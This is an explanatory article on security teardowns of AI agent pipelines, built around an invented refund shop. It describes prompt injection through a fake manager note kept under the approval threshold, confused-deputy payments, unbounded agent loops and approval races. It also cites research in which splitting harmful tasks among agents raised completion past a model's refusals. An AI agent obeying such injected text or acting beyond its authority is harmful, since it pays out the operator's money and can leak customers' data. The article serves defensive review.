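# Security review of one's own AI agent pipeline: how teams find flaws that can bring down the whole system

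## What an agent pipeline is and what a teardown looks for

An agent pipeline is a software system in which several AI agents divide a job, pass results along and act on the outside world. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, calling a tool and reading the result until some condition ends the loop. Companies use agents to answer customers, change code, search records and move money. A security review examines how the whole pipeline could fail, whether from an attack or from ordinary faults. One form of review is the teardown, a time-limited adversarial exercise in which a team tries to show how its own pipeline can fail.

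In May 2026, six cyber agencies from five countries issued joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). When the American agency CISA (2026) announced the guidance, it said that agents' autonomy and interconnectedness create new risks, including privilege escalation, in which someone gains permissions that nobody meant to grant.

### One job, from email to payment

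An invented online shop handles refund requests by email. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The email joins a queue, and a worker, a process that handles one job at a time from start to finish, picks it up. The shop runs several workers in parallel so that customers don't have to wait on a busy morning.

Each worker follows the orchestrator, the program or agent that assigns steps to agents, passes results between them and decides when the job is done. In this shop the orchestrator is ordinary code. It opens a task record for the request and starts a reader agent, which reads the email and adds a summary to the record with the order number, the complaint and the amount the customer wants back. A lookup agent then uses a tool to query the order database and adds the price, the delivery date and any earlier refunds. A tool is any function that an agent can call to read or change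 something outside the model, such as a database, a file or a payment service. Finally, the refund agent reads the record, chooses an amount and calls the payment tool. Refunds of up to $100 go out at once, but for anything larger the job pauses until a member of staff approves the refund.

The task record is shared state, meaning records, files or memory that more than one agent or step reads and writes. The agents in this shop never exchange messages directly, and the refund agent gets all its information about the customer or the order from that record. This makes the record a good place to look for flaws.

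The set-up is ordinary. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* lists issuing refunds among the actions that suit a customer-support agent, and OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists "authorizing large refunds" among those that should trigger human oversight. The $100 threshold is meant to avoid two problems that AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* describes. Sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamp approvals, and sending none leaves the agents without any limit.

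Pipelines differ in how much they leave to a model. Anthropic distinguishes workflows, where code fixes the path in advance, from agents, where the model directs its own steps. The shop mixes the two, since code fixes the order of the three agents and each agent picks its own tool calls. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes many production systems as a similar mix, in which developers define the permitted steps, with approvals and state updates at set points, and the model makes local decisions. Other designs also put a model in charge of the plan. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) calls the design orchestrator-worker when a central agent plans and steers, and router-worker when a central agent passes work to specialists. These two designs are the most frequent in studies of deployed systems on one framework platform.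 A reviewer should find out early which kind of pipeline is under review, because the diagram doesn't show what a job will cost when a model decides how many calls to make.

### Three families of flaw

A teardown looks for pipeline-destroying flaws, whose effects spread beyond one bad answer and halt, corrupt, bankrupt or hijack the pipeline. If the reader agent writes "toaster" for "kettle", the effect is limited to one customer getting a puzzling reply. The effects of a flaw can spread without an attacker. In *Agentic Security*, a talk for the software-security nonprofit OWASP, Sotiropoulos (2026) describes an agent that misclassifies harmless network traffic as a coordinated attack. The agents downstream treat the alert as authoritative and start shutting down the network they are meant to protect.

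Such flaws fall into three families, and the refund pipeline can suffer from all of them.

The first is a crossed trust boundary. A trust boundary is a point where data or a request passes from a source with less authority to a component with more. Suppose a customer adds a line to the email that looks like an internal note saying a manager has agreed to a $95 refund. The reader agent includes the note in its summary. The task record now contains the customer's text alongside facts from the shop's database, with nothing to tell them apart, so the refund agent pays.

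This is prompt injection, in which someone places text in data an agent reads and the agent treats it as an instruction. The weakness is older than agent pipelines. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) dates an early disclosure to May 2022, when researchers at Preamble warned OpenAI that embedded commands could make GPT-3 ignore safety instructions. In a plain chatbot the result is a bad reply, but the shop's refund agent has permission to pay out money, and the injected text in effect lets the customer use that permission. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, a term that OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) applies to agents with higher privileges than the user they serve. At $95 the refund stays under the approval threshold, so no person sees it, and nothing stops a thousand other people from sending the same line. The inbox is only one of the pipeline's boundaries,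 and a proper design analysis lists them all.

The second family is resource exhaustion, which means using up tokens (the units of text by which model providers charge), money, memory, disk, worker slots or rate limits until the pipeline stops or becomes too expensive to run. An innocent typing error is enough to cause it. For example, a customer enters an order number that does not exist. The lookup agent finds nothing and records that. The refund agent has no price, so it marks the record incomplete. The orchestrator sends incomplete records back to the lookup agent, so the cycle repeats.

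The builders may well have set a limit. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe a cap on turns or iterations as a common stopping condition. But suppose the shop allows each agent ten turns and the count resets whenever the orchestrator starts the agent. One trip round the loop can then take up to twenty model calls, and the number of trips has no limit. The shop lacks an effective bound, which is a limit, enforced outside the model, that covers the whole repeated path and halts it. A few such emails will occupy every worker, and the bill grows faster than the number of trips if each trip lengthens the record the next one must read.

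Published research covers this family less than its simplicity might suggest. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems in *SoK* and found limited systematic evidence on deliberate resource exhaustion. Their main direct evidence is one attack in which blocking behaviour spreads from agent to agent.

The third family is the state race, a fault where the result depends on the order in which concurrent steps read and write shared state. Say a customer asks for a $140 refund. That is over the threshold, so the job pauses until a member of staff checks the record and approves the refund. Meanwhile, the customer sends a second email about the same order, mentioning $1,400, and a second worker merges it into the same task record. When the first job resumes, the refund agent reads the amount from the record, finds a valid approval next to it and pays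 $1,400.

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, because something passes a check and then changes before the action that relied on the check. The second email could be malicious or contain a typo. Either way, approving any refund no longer guarantees anything about the payment that follows. Similar race conditions can make two workers each pay the same refund.

### Why testing the model alone misses these flaws

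No component broke in any of the three failures. The reader agent summarised the email as asked, the lookup agent correctly reported that no such order exists, and the member of staff approved the amount on the screen. A test of the language model on its own could pass every step, because the fault lies in what the pipeline does with the results.

A better model helps with some of these failures more than others. It is more likely to ignore the fake staff note, and it may stop after the fortieth identical lookup. But it can't detect the switched amount unless the record shows which amount the person approved, which depends on how the builders designed the record.

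Yang and colleagues describe a real attack with the same structure as the fake note. Outside content enters a multi-agent system, and trusted agents relay it until it reaches an agent with the privilege to run code or send email. The input may be allowed, the intermediate task may look reasonable, and the final action may be valid for the agent that directly requested it. The violation appears only when someone traces where the instruction came from and whose authority it carried at each step. To check whether a failure comes from the multi-agent system, they suggest removing the connection between the agents and running the case again. If the failure persists unchanged, a single agent would have had it anyway. A teardown team can use the result to decide where to make the repair.

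The best controlled evidence comes from *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), which kept the model fixed and varied the arrangement around it. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 100 harmful tasks to carry out in a web browser. Working alone, the model refused 75 at the planning stage and completed 10. When an orchestrator split each task among four specialists, for navigating, filling in forms, scrolling and clicking, the number completed rose to 31. A specialist that receives only an instruction such as "click this button" sees little of the harmful task and so has little to refuse.

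Dividing work among agents doesn't always make a system less safe. When the orchestrator instead supervised a single executor one action at a time, the same model completed only 3 harmful tasks, fewer than it did alone. Hagag and colleagues conclude that no single design is universally safer. The percentages don't transfer to the shop, because GPT-4o is an old model and the attacker in this experiment was the user, whereas the shop has to worry about strangers' emails. The experiment still matters for a teardown because the refusal rate measured on the model alone was a poor guide to what the assembled system would do.

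Practitioners report much the same. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) draws on a year of attacks by the company's own testers on deployed systems. It names several kinds of failure that testers will not find "by model-level evaluation alone". In one, an agent claims permissions it does not have and the orchestrator fails to check the claim. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) asks security teams to test full workflows and the dependencies between agents, as well as isolated model behaviour.

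### Where the practice comes from

The practice of appointing someone to play the enemy comes from the military. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the opponent. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency used such teams to test its own classified computer systems. Spaceflight had a similar practice that didn't require an enemy. In 1964 the engineer Walter C. Williams described "tiger teams" of specialists assigned to hunt down every possible source of failure in a spacecraft subsystem, which is quite close to what a teardown team does.

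Red teaming became narrower when it was applied to AI. Majumdar and colleagues complain that testers now concentrate on flaws in individual models and overlook the systems around them. They also argue that testing something already built misses red teaming's original purpose of challenging a plan while it could still change. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) similarly argues, from a security perspective, that a vulnerability in a complex AI system is unlikely to be in the model alone and more likely to stem from dependencies on other software.

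Threat modelling, the second ancestor, starts from the design. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, asked Microsoft's product teams to work through six categories of threat during the design phase: spoofing of identity, tampering, repudiation (a user can deny an act and nobody can prove otherwise), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The initials give the method its name, STRIDE. Some of their points seem to fit agents well. They list infinite or very long loops under denial of service, and they warn that a system is typically no more secure than its weakest link. Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, describes a later version of the method that centred on diagrams of how data flows through a product, with teams considering the threats to each element.

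The third ancestor is deliberate fault injection. Netflix built a program, Chaos Monkey, that shuts down randomly chosen machines in its live service during working hours, when engineers are on hand to respond. Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017) explain in *Chaos Engineering* that engineers should treat a collection of services as one system, disturb it and watch a measure that reflects what users get, which at Netflix is the number of video streams starting each second. A refund shop might watch correct refunds per hour. In one of their examples, a server slows under load while a client keeps adding requests for it to an unlimited queue, until the client runs out of memory and fails. In another, a cache stores a temporary error and returns it in response to later requests. Neither case involves an attacker, and Basiri and colleagues point out that finding such failures requires testing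 the services together.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

A teardown draws on all three traditions, and its methods yield different kinds of evidence. Design analysis can show, before anyone writes code, where a stranger's text can reach a part of the pipeline that is allowed to make payments. Code review can establish that a loop has no effective limit, or that email text reaches the payment call without a check, even on paths that no test runs. Attack trials show that a particular boundary fails and how often, though no number of failed attacks proves that it will hold. Load tests show at what volume, and on what sort of email, the pipeline runs out of money, memory or time, and whether its limits take effect before then. State tests show whether records and payments stay correct when steps overlap, repeat or stop halfway. The record of deployed systems shows which failures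 have already happened to real operators, but it is a weak guide to how common they are, since operators publish only some of what goes wrong.

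## Design analysis: listing every trust boundary

Design analysis means listing every trust boundary in the pipeline and noting, for each one, what guards against misuse besides the model's own judgement. It is a form of threat modelling, which OWASP sums up in four questions: what the team is building, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the team did the job well enough.

### Building the list

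The work starts with an inventory of components, credentials and data stores. The refund shop's components are the inbox, the queue, the workers, the orchestrator, the three agents, the order database, the payment service and the screen where staff approve large refunds. Credentials need their own entries because they determine what a misled agent can do. If the lookup agent's database account can also edit orders, the team should record that, even if the agent's instructions mention only reading.

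The stores include the task records and anything else kept after a job ends. Suppose the shop has recently given the refund agent a memory. After each job, the agent saves a short note, such as "cracked kettles don't need a photo", and loads these notes at the start of later jobs.

Tool descriptions belong in the inventory too. Many pipelines connect agents to tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, points out that the model chooses tools by reading free-text descriptions, which the protocol doesn't validate. Anyone who can edit a description can therefore steer the agent without changing the code.

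Next the team draws a data-flow diagram. *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, describes its four kinds of element: external entities (such as customers), processes, data stores, and the data flows between them. The team first draws the whole system as one box, then breaks it into its parts. In an agent pipeline, each agent is a process, and the task record and the memory are data stores. The diagram also needs the return arrows, including the one for incomplete records going back to the lookup agent.

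The team then marks every place where authority changes. A simple test is whether the sender could have done directly what the receiver is about to do. A customer can't write to the task record but the reader agent can, so there is a boundary between them. The reader agent can't make payments but the refund agent can, so there is another boundary between those two. Both agents belong to the shop, so a team that drew only one boundary, around the company's systems, would miss the one between them.

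Finally, the team records who can write the data at each crossing, who acts on it, with what permission, and what check exists outside the model. For the shop as it stands, six of the crossings look like this:

| Crossing | Who can write the data | Who acts on it | With what permission | Check outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email to reader agent | Anyone with an email address | Reader agent | Write to the task record | None |
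| Summary to task record | Reader agent, largely in the customer's words | Orchestrator and later agents | Choose the next step | None |
| Task record to refund agent | Reader agent, lookup agent, any worker that merges a second email | Refund agent | Pay up to $100 unaided | The $100 threshold |
| Tool output to lookup agent | The shop's order system, and customers through delivery notes | Lookup agent | Write to the task record | None |
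| Memory to later jobs | Refund agent, drawing on any earlier job | Refund agent in every later job | Pay up to $100 unaided | The $100 threshold |
| Approval to payment | Staff, and any worker that changes the record afterwards | Refund agent | Pay any amount | An approval must exist |

The column for who can write the data takes the most thought. Each order in the order database includes a delivery note that the customer typed at checkout, so customers can write some of the data even though it looks like the shop's own. The lookup agent reads that note when it fetches the order.

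An entry of "none" is not always a flaw. The shop wants strangers to email it, and no filter can decide who has a genuine complaint. But there needs to be a sound check somewhere between the email and the payment, and the table doesn't appear to list one. The $100 threshold limits the size of a wrong payment but doesn't establish that the shop owes anything, and the approval check establishes only that somebody approved something.

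The payment tool is a good place for a repair, since every refund passes through it. Ordinary code there could reject any refund larger than the order price minus earlier refunds, and send money only to the card that paid. For large refunds, it could require an approval that names the same order and amount. These checks would not stop a customer from getting a refund by lying about a cracked kettle, which might also work on a human clerk.

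### The confused deputy and the laundered summary

The payment service already checks that the request comes from the refund agent and that the agent is allowed to make payments. Both checks pass even when the agent is acting on a fake staff note written by a customer. This is the confused deputy problem, in which a component acts for someone with less authority than it has, and the permission check covers only the component.

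OWASP gives the example of an attacker who tricks an agent with database access into running queries the attacker couldn't run directly. It recommends giving the agent the least privilege it needs when it acts for a user, and checking that the user is authorized to take the action. The shop's customers have no payment permissions to check, so the equivalent is to check the order to see what the shop owes.

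The problem gets worse when another agent sits in between. Even a reader agent that nobody has compromised can put the fake note into its summary, and the record then gives the reader agent as the author of the claim. The summary also drops the odd formatting that might have made someone suspicious, and a filter that searches for commands will find only a statement of fact. The refund agent is likely to accept the claim because the reader agent's summaries are normally right.

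Unintentional errors spread between agents the same way. In an OWASP example, one agent misreads a suspicious financial transaction as legitimate, and other agents then validate the error and act on it.

A reviewer can guard against laundering by listing, for each crossing, everyone whose words could have reached the data, no matter how many agents have rewritten them since. A summary deserves no more trust than the least trusted text that went into it. The builders can also restrict what crosses. If the reader agent can pass on only an order number, an amount and a complaint type from a fixed list, it can't pass on a note from a manager. The customer can still supply a false amount, so the payment tool needs its own check.

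### Three methods applied to one crossing

A reviewer can use several established methods to identify what might go wrong at each trust boundary on the list, and the methods reveal different problems. The crossing from the task record to the refund agent is a good test case because money depends on it.

STRIDE, Microsoft's set of six threat categories, works from the type of each element in the diagram. Scandariato and colleagues reproduce the standard mapping. External entities are open to spoofing and repudiation, while data flows and data stores are open to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. Processes are open to all six, so a reviewer takes the refund agent through the whole set:

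- Spoofing: the customer's text passes for a manager's note.
- Tampering: a second email changes the amount after staff have approved it.
- Repudiation: the log shows that the refund agent paid, but nobody can establish whose claim it relied on.
- Information disclosure: the record contains an address and past refunds, which the agent might repeat in a reply to the wrong person.
- Denial of service: a record with no price goes round the loop and holds up a worker.
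- Elevation of privilege: the customer gains the use of the agent's permission to pay.

A reviewer thinking only about prompt injection could easily have missed the repudiation and denial-of-service entries. But such broad coverage produces long lists of threats. The diagrams in Scandariato and colleagues' study averaged about 14 elements, and an exhaustive analysis would have produced 214 threats on average. Microsoft's documentation therefore lets analysts treat elements of the same type as one. This is risky in an agent pipeline, where the reader agent and the refund agent are both processes but only the refund agent can issue refunds.

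The fake note fits STRIDE's categories, as the list above shows, although critics say that STRIDE doesn't fit AI. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, argues that it is too narrow to cover attacks on machine learning, unpredictable autonomous behaviour and interactions between agents. Thinking of the fake note in the first place is harder than classifying it, and there is some evidence that applying STRIDE mechanically won't prompt a team to think of it.

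In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026), Adamov, Fucci and colleagues gave Microsoft's STRIDE-based tool the diagrams and descriptions of two deliberately insecure applications. An expert judged that its output covered 39 of the 70 known vulnerabilities. In the banking application, it covered every session-management and client-side flaw but none of the ten flaws in the AI customer-support feature. The researchers were comparing it with their own AI-based tool, which did better, and they didn't count false alarms. Microsoft's tool applies a fixed library of threats, and a person working through STRIDE's six categories might do better or worse.

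An attack tree starts from what the attacker wants. The goal goes at the root, and the branches are ways to reach it. Some steps are alternatives, some must all succeed, and some must succeed in a particular order. A small tree for the shop might look like this:

- Goal: obtain a refund that the shop doesn't owe (any branch is enough)
  - Persuade the refund agent (all of these)
    - Put a false claim in front of it through an email, a delivery note or a memory
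    - Have the agent accept the claim
    - Keep the amount to $100 or less
  - Change an approved amount (in this order)
    - Get staff to approve a genuine request
    - Send a second email that alters the record before the job resumes
  - Get paid twice (in this order)
    - Have two workers pick up the same request
    - Have both pay before either records the payment

The tree helps the team decide where to focus. Persuading the agent and changing an approved amount both end in a payment request that doesn't match the order or the approval, so the checks proposed for the payment tool would stop most of the attacks in both branches. They would not stop the double payment, because each worker could see an order with no earlier refund. A tree is also limited to the goals its creators thought of, and a team that started from this one would have missed the customer's address leaking into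 a reply.

MAESTRO, Huang's framework, divides an agent system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem, where agents interact with users and applications. The analyst lists threats within each layer and across layers, then ranks all the threats, plans fixes and keeps monitoring.

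For the same crossing, the model layer covers the refund agent's difficulty in telling a record's facts from its instructions, and the data layer covers tampering with the record. The framework layer covers the software library that pastes the record into the agent's prompt and might run the fields together. The infrastructure layer covers any other programs on the worker's machine that can write to the same database. The observability layer covers logs, which may expose customers' details or may have been altered to hide a payment. The security layer includes AI agents that do security work, so the same false note might also fool a fraud-screening agent if the shop had one. The ecosystem layer covers misuse of the payment tool.

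Most of what MAESTRO adds here concerns parts of the system outside the data flow marked by the arrow, such as the prompt-building library and the other programs on the machine. Neither the STRIDE pass nor the attack tree led to these. But working through MAESTRO's layers produces long lists with no natural stopping point, and Huang supports the framework with examples, without a trial of whether people who use it find more flaws. For a small team, it is probably most useful as a check for forgotten parts of the system after the team has analyzed the trust boundary crossings.

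### Threat lists as prompts for the reviewer

OWASP's catalogue of agent threats has 17 entries, labelled T1 to T17. The reviewer starts with a series of questions, such as whether the agent works out its own steps and whether it relies on stored memory. An entry becomes a finding only when the reviewer can trace a path for that threat through the pipeline under review.

Used that way, the list is useful. The memory entry describes an attacker who plants incorrect refund policies in memory that several customer-service agents share. Almost the same thing could happen to the shop. If one customer's story about kettles and photos were saved as a general rule, it would affect every later refund. Another entry describes attackers who overwhelm the people meant to supervise the system. For the shop, this raises the question of what happens to the approval screen when four hundred requests for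 $101 arrive on the same morning.

OWASP also publishes a separate guide for multi-agent systems. In *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) compared it with 17 classes of threat drawn from research and deployments, and judged that it missed ten and covered seven only in part. Some of the missing classes involve agents gaining authority by accident. In one, an agent assigned to verify work inherits the power to carry it out. In another, a planning agent overrides a verifier's objections and forces a risky step through.

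Other gaps can cause failures without an attacker. Instructions can change in meaning as they pass down a chain of agents. A security filter that cleans up text may also remove context that a later agent needs. In the shop, such a filter might delete the sentence in which a customer mentions having already received a replacement kettle.

Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt derived the 17 classes from argument and example scenarios. They did not test how often these problems occur or whether reviewers find more with the longer list. The classes also overlap, and several, such as agents that optimise for a score instead of the task, are as much about quality as security. The count of ten is therefore a poor measure of how incomplete the guide is, but it is better evidence that a review isn't complete once reviewers have worked through a published list.

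### When every part passes

A team could apply all of this one component at a time and still approve a dangerous system. In *Threat modeling agentic AI*, security consultant Schneider (2026) illustrates this with a company's email assistant. Access to the mailbox requires a login. The system filters the documents it retrieves, only authorised people can change the model's instructions, and the tools have a list of permitted actions. Each part looks sound when reviewed alone. Yet an email can influence which documents the assistant retrieves, and those documents can change its plan so that it calls a permitted tool and sends private data out. Schneider cites EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft Copilot that could be exploited in this way without a click from the user.

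In the refund shop, a component review might accept the reader agent because it has no power to pay. It might also accept the refund agent because it reads only an internal record. The second judgement is wrong because it trusts the record based on the name of the data store and ignores who could have influenced the record's contents.

In response, Schneider proposes reviewing the paths through a system as well as its parts. The team picks an entry point, invents a concrete scenario and follows it through the system's inputs, planning, tools, memory and messages between agents. It turns the most serious scenarios into attack trees, then assumes that each proposed control fails and works out what would happen next. Finally, it looks for any session that combines private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside, a combination that the programmer Simon Willison calls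 the "lethal trifecta". Schneider presents this method as an addition to traditional threat modelling and draws on consulting experience, but gives no measurements.

Some evidence from ordinary software also supports this. Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, in *Finding security threats that matter*, compared STRIDE with a variant called eSTRIDE in two industrial case studies. Participants found the same number of threats in a given time with either method, but those using eSTRIDE found twice as many high-priority ones. Analysts using eSTRIDE follow scenarios instead of going element by element, but they also identify valuable assets first and rank the consequences, so the result can't be attributed to the scenarios alone.

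Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, go further and put numbers on whole paths. Their case is an AI assistant for healthcare, and one of the attacker's goals is to interfere with medical procedures. They score each step with the exploitability formula from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the security industry's standard scale:

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

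The four factors are how remotely an attacker can work (attack vector), how demanding the conditions are (attack complexity), what privileges the attacker needs, and whether another user must do something. A higher score means an easier attack. The overall score is that of the easiest option when an attacker has alternatives, and that of the hardest step when several steps must all succeed.

In the prompt-injection path, the attacker must gain control of what reaches the model before delivering the malicious text. The attacker can gain control in five ways, from stealing a user's login to being a malicious user, and the easiest scores 3.89. Delivering the text also scores 3.89, so the path scores 3.89. Prompt guardrails alone reduce the path's score to 2.22. Hardening against all five methods of gaining control reduces it to 1.62, and adding guardrails and human approval does not lower it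 further. Hardening against only one method achieves little because the attacker can use another.

This reasoning about bottlenecks is useful, but the numbers should be read with caution. Nagaraja and Bahsi assigned the scores themselves, using values from published vulnerabilities that resemble each step, and they studied only one case. Once they add the severity of the goal, many different paths score about 7.5 out of 10. They advise using the scores to rank and compare paths, but warn against treating paths with equal scores as equivalent.

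One of their rules also seems to understate the risk. It treats an attack as hard to deliver if at least half of the entry points are hard to use. In their own example, making one of the two entry points harder is therefore enough to lower the delivery step's score. But the other entry point is as easy as before, and a sensible attacker would use it.

The refund shop also differs from the healthcare assistant in that its inbox is open to the public by design, so an attacker can send text to the reader agent without first gaining control of anything. Almost all the protection has to come after the text arrives.

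### How much people find

All these methods depend on people noticing threats. Researchers have measured how well people do this, mostly with students analysing ordinary software. The two important measures are precision, the share of reported threats that are correct, and recall, the share of real threats that the team found.

Scandariato and colleagues asked 41 master's students in ten teams to apply STRIDE to a digital publishing system. The average team reported 21.1 correct threats and 4.9 wrong ones, and overlooked 38.7. Precision was 0.81, but average recall, calculated from the team figures, was about 0.36. Teams found between 8 and 53 correct threats, and those that spent longer did not reliably find more. Each correct threat took an average of 33 minutes to find, excluding the time to write it up. The students seemed unaware of how much they had missed.

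Later experiments tested whether it helps to look at pairs of interacting components instead of one element at a time. *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (2018) reports the original experiment, with 110 students. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) reports a repeat with 45 students, nearly all working in teams of two.

| Study | How teams analysed the diagram | Correct threats per team | Wrong threats per team | Average precision |
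|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues | By element | 21.1 | 4.9 | 0.81 |
| *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* | By element | 14.3 | 14.2 | 0.62 |
| *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* | By interaction | 11.6 | 15 | 0.58 |
| Mbaka and Tuma | By element | 5.3 | 11.3 | 0.40 |
| Mbaka and Tuma | By interaction | 5.9 | 9.5 | 0.43 |

Neither experiment found a significant difference in precision between the two approaches. The replication didn't establish that they were equivalent either, and it didn't measure recall. It's still plausible that looking beyond single components helps, but there is no clear evidence that considering two components instead of one makes people more accurate.

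The drop in precision between the two studies probably has little to do with STRIDE. Mbaka and Tuma's students worked in smaller teams than those in the original study and had about two hours rather than about four. Mbaka and Tuma also marked a threat as wrong if it lacked a description or a stated assumption, and one pair of their students submitted 70 threats, of which 63 were wrong. In both studies, students found fewer threats of repudiation and elevation of privilege than of the other kinds. This is a problem for agent pipelines because the confused deputy is a case of elevation of privilege.

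No one has shown that these figures apply to professionals reviewing agents. Still, results varied between teams using the same method, which is a good reason to have two groups build the list separately and compare. Reviewers should also expect some entries to be wrong and assume that even a tidy list has gaps.

### What a diagram cannot show

Even a careful reviewer will miss some flaws because the drawing can't show them. An arrow shows that data can pass, but not how often or in what order. The approval and the customer's second email both appear as arrows into the task record, but the drawing doesn't show that the email may arrive between the approval and the payment. The arrow back to the lookup agent looks the same whether a job uses it once or four hundred times.

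A diagram also can't show what a model will do with the text it receives. It can show that the fake note reaches the refund agent, but only attack trials can measure how often the agent treats it as true. Diagrams have no symbol for a sentence whose meaning carries over from one job to the next. Schneider makes a similar complaint about STRIDE, which has no category for an attacker's intent that stays inactive in text until a later step uses it.

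It isn't even clear how much the data flow diagram helps people judge the threats they have listed. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024), the published plan for an experiment on this question, notes that earlier studies of threat analysis had not investigated how to help people decide whether a proposed threat is real.

The main practical limit of a diagram is that it shows only the connections known to the people who drew it. A developer may have given two agents the same database password to save time, or left a debugging tool connected after launch. The diagram would still show the lookup agent as able only to read orders, even if its password allowed more. To find out what the agent can do, someone has to read the configuration and the code.

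## Code analysis: finding unbounded loops and unsafe data paths before running anything

Static analysis means examining a program's code without running it. Most of this examination is usually automated, using a program called a scanner or analyser. Two kinds of flaw are especially visible in code: loops with no limit, and paths that carry text from untrusted sources to operations that can do harm.

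### How frameworks hide what agents do

General-purpose scanners such as CodeQL and Semgrep analyze what is explicit in the code, such as one function calling another. But many agent pipelines use a framework such as LangGraph or CrewAI, a software library that runs the agents. The developer declares which tools an agent has, which agents it can hand a job to and which step follows which. The framework makes the calls while the pipeline runs, often in response to the model's output, so they don't appear in the developer's code.

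*AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research agent that can search the web and hand its job to an operations agent, which can send email. The two agents share a stored session. No line of the program connects the web search to the email tool, yet text from a web page could pass through the handoff or the session and influence an email. A scanner that follows only function calls would miss this path. Wang and colleagues wrote an analyser that translates the declarations of five frameworks into one kind of graph. It reported 238 risky paths from prompts to tools in 5,399 agent programs.

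### Loops without an effective bound

The shop's endless lookups are an example of an infinite agentic loop, a term used in *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The paper's analyser, IAL-Scan, searches code for such loops. One example comes from Bisheng, an open-source agent project. A function sends a conversation to a model, which may answer or ask for a web search. If the model asks for a search, the function adds the request and a tool message to the conversation and calls the model again. This continues until the model stops asking for tools.

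IAL-Scan first extracts facts from the code. For Bisheng, it records a loop, a costly model call inside the loop, a list of messages that grows on each pass, and an exit that depends on the model's output. It also looks for limits, such as a timeout or a maximum number of turns. Rules for eight frameworks add facts that aren't explicit in the code, so handoffs and workflow edges also count as steps.

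It then joins these facts into a dependence graph, whose arrows show which step can lead to which, including through tool calls and retries after errors. It finds feedback paths by looking for groups of steps in which every step can lead to every other. It drops any group that an agent's entry point can't reach, or that neither does anything resource-intensive nor adds to stored state. It also drops familiar harmless loops, such as those that page through a list of results.

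The last step tests whether an effective bound covers the path. IAL-Scan works out what decides whether the loop continues, which could be a fixed condition, the model's output, a tool's result or an error. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a bound. Bisheng's loop will normally end, because models usually stop calling tools eventually, but nothing in the function forces it to. The function has a break statement, but it only exits a loop inside the main one.

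The refund shop limits each agent to ten turns, but it fails the test for a different reason. The limit on the inner agent doesn't cover an outer loop that keeps restarting that agent, a mistake Hou and colleagues also describe. The shop could fix this with a counter in the task record. The orchestrator would add one to it on every trip, never reset it, and pass the job to a member of staff after the third trip.

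Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 Python repositories. The static steps produced 340 candidates in 264 projects. A language model then discarded those that seemed harmless, leaving 74 reports. Two of the researchers read each report and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%. In the six false alarms, the loop did have a limit, such as a counter outside it, but the analyser failed to connect the two.

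The most common patterns were retries without a limit (17 cases), repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between agents with no cap on turns (14). In a sample assistant published by NVIDIA, when the model returns an empty reply, the code adds a request for "a real output" and tries again, with no cap on attempts.

The researchers confirmed these failures by reading the code, so the count doesn't show how often such loops fail to stop in production or how many resources they use. Measuring resource use requires load tests like those in *Autonomy Comes with Costs*.

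The weak point is the language model that filters the candidates. In three runs on the same 340 candidates, the final reports included 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures, so the model sometimes discarded real ones. Filtering makes sense for thousands of repositories, but a team checking its own pipeline can read every candidate, since there were about 1.3 per affected project.

IAL-Scan handles only Python projects built with the eight frameworks, and its support for custom schedulers is limited. If the shop's orchestrator put incomplete jobs back on the queue, the analyser might not detect the loop. Hou and colleagues also exclude floods of network traffic, exhaustion of the underlying infrastructure, prompts designed to waste the model's computation, and malicious changes to a framework.

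### Following a stranger's text to a dangerous call

Taint analysis treats data from outside as tainted and follows it through the program. The data enters at a source and could do harm at a sink, which is an operation such as running code or querying a database. A sanitiser is code that makes the data safe before it reaches a sink. The analyser reports paths from a source to a sink that have no adequate sanitiser. In the refund shop, the sources include the customer's email and the delivery note, and the payment tool is a sink. Checking the amount against the order would be a sanitiser.

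*Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a scanner that applies taint analysis to Python agents. It traces data from function inputs and model replies to sinks. It gives more weight to findings in functions that agents can call as tools, and much less to findings where the data passes through a known sanitiser. It also checks configuration files for exposed passwords and for tool servers with too much access to files.

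On a test set of 42 known flaws, Agent Audit found 40 and raised 6 false alarms. Semgrep found 10 and Bandit, a Python scanner, found 11, both without false alarms. Zhang and colleagues built the test set themselves, and about half of its flaws are exposed credentials or faults in tool-server configuration, which Semgrep hardly covers.

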